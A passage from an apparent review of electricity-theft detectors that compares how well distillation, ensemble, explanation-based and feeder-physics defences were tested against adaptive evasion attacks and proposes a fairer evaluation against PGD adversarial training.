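The obstacle to extra metering is cost, and *EnThM* considers a proposed double-metering system impractical for that reason. In its alternative, neighbourhood-level checks cover buildings, building-level checks cover homes, and current use is compared with use in the same period a year earlier. However, these checks appear to rely on the smart meters' own readings. They can detect a sudden change but, unlike a separate feeder meter, can't detect a thief who has reported half of their true consumption from the start.

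### Baselines and adaptive attacks

None of these studies is known to have compared its defence with a properly adversarially trained detector, and few let the attacker adapt to the defence.

| Defence | Attacker in the test | Adversarially trained baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation, Li and colleagues | Black-box, not adapted to distillation | None |
| Sequential ensemble, Takiddin and colleagues | White-box by description, but the samples may target other models | None |
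| Clustered ensemble, Elgarhy and colleagues | Black-box and gray-box, with varying knowledge of the defence | Possibly among the unnamed benchmark defences |
| Explanations, *XAI-Based Accurate Anomaly Detector That Is Robust Against Black-Box Evasion Attacks* | Black-box, unaware of the defence | None |
| Graphon network, Aboelmagd and colleagues | No knowledge of the grid or detector | None |
| Feeder physics with a convolutional network, Anderson and Yu | Learned against the detectors and saw their scores | None |

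Anderson and Yu's test is the clearest case of an attacker trained against the defence in place, and that attacker made modest gains. Elgarhy and colleagues' tests are the next clearest because some of their attackers knew about the defence, but the abstract doesn't describe how they used that knowledge.

Only Zhang et al. make a direct comparison, and they found that adversarial training helped more than distillation. Their abstract doesn't describe the training, so even this may not be a fair test of what PGD training can do.

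A fair comparison would train the rival defence and a PGD-trained network on the same customers, set both to the same false alarm rate, and attack each with full knowledge of its design. It should also test the defences combined, because a developer could group customers, train each group's detector adversarially and check its alarms against the feeder.
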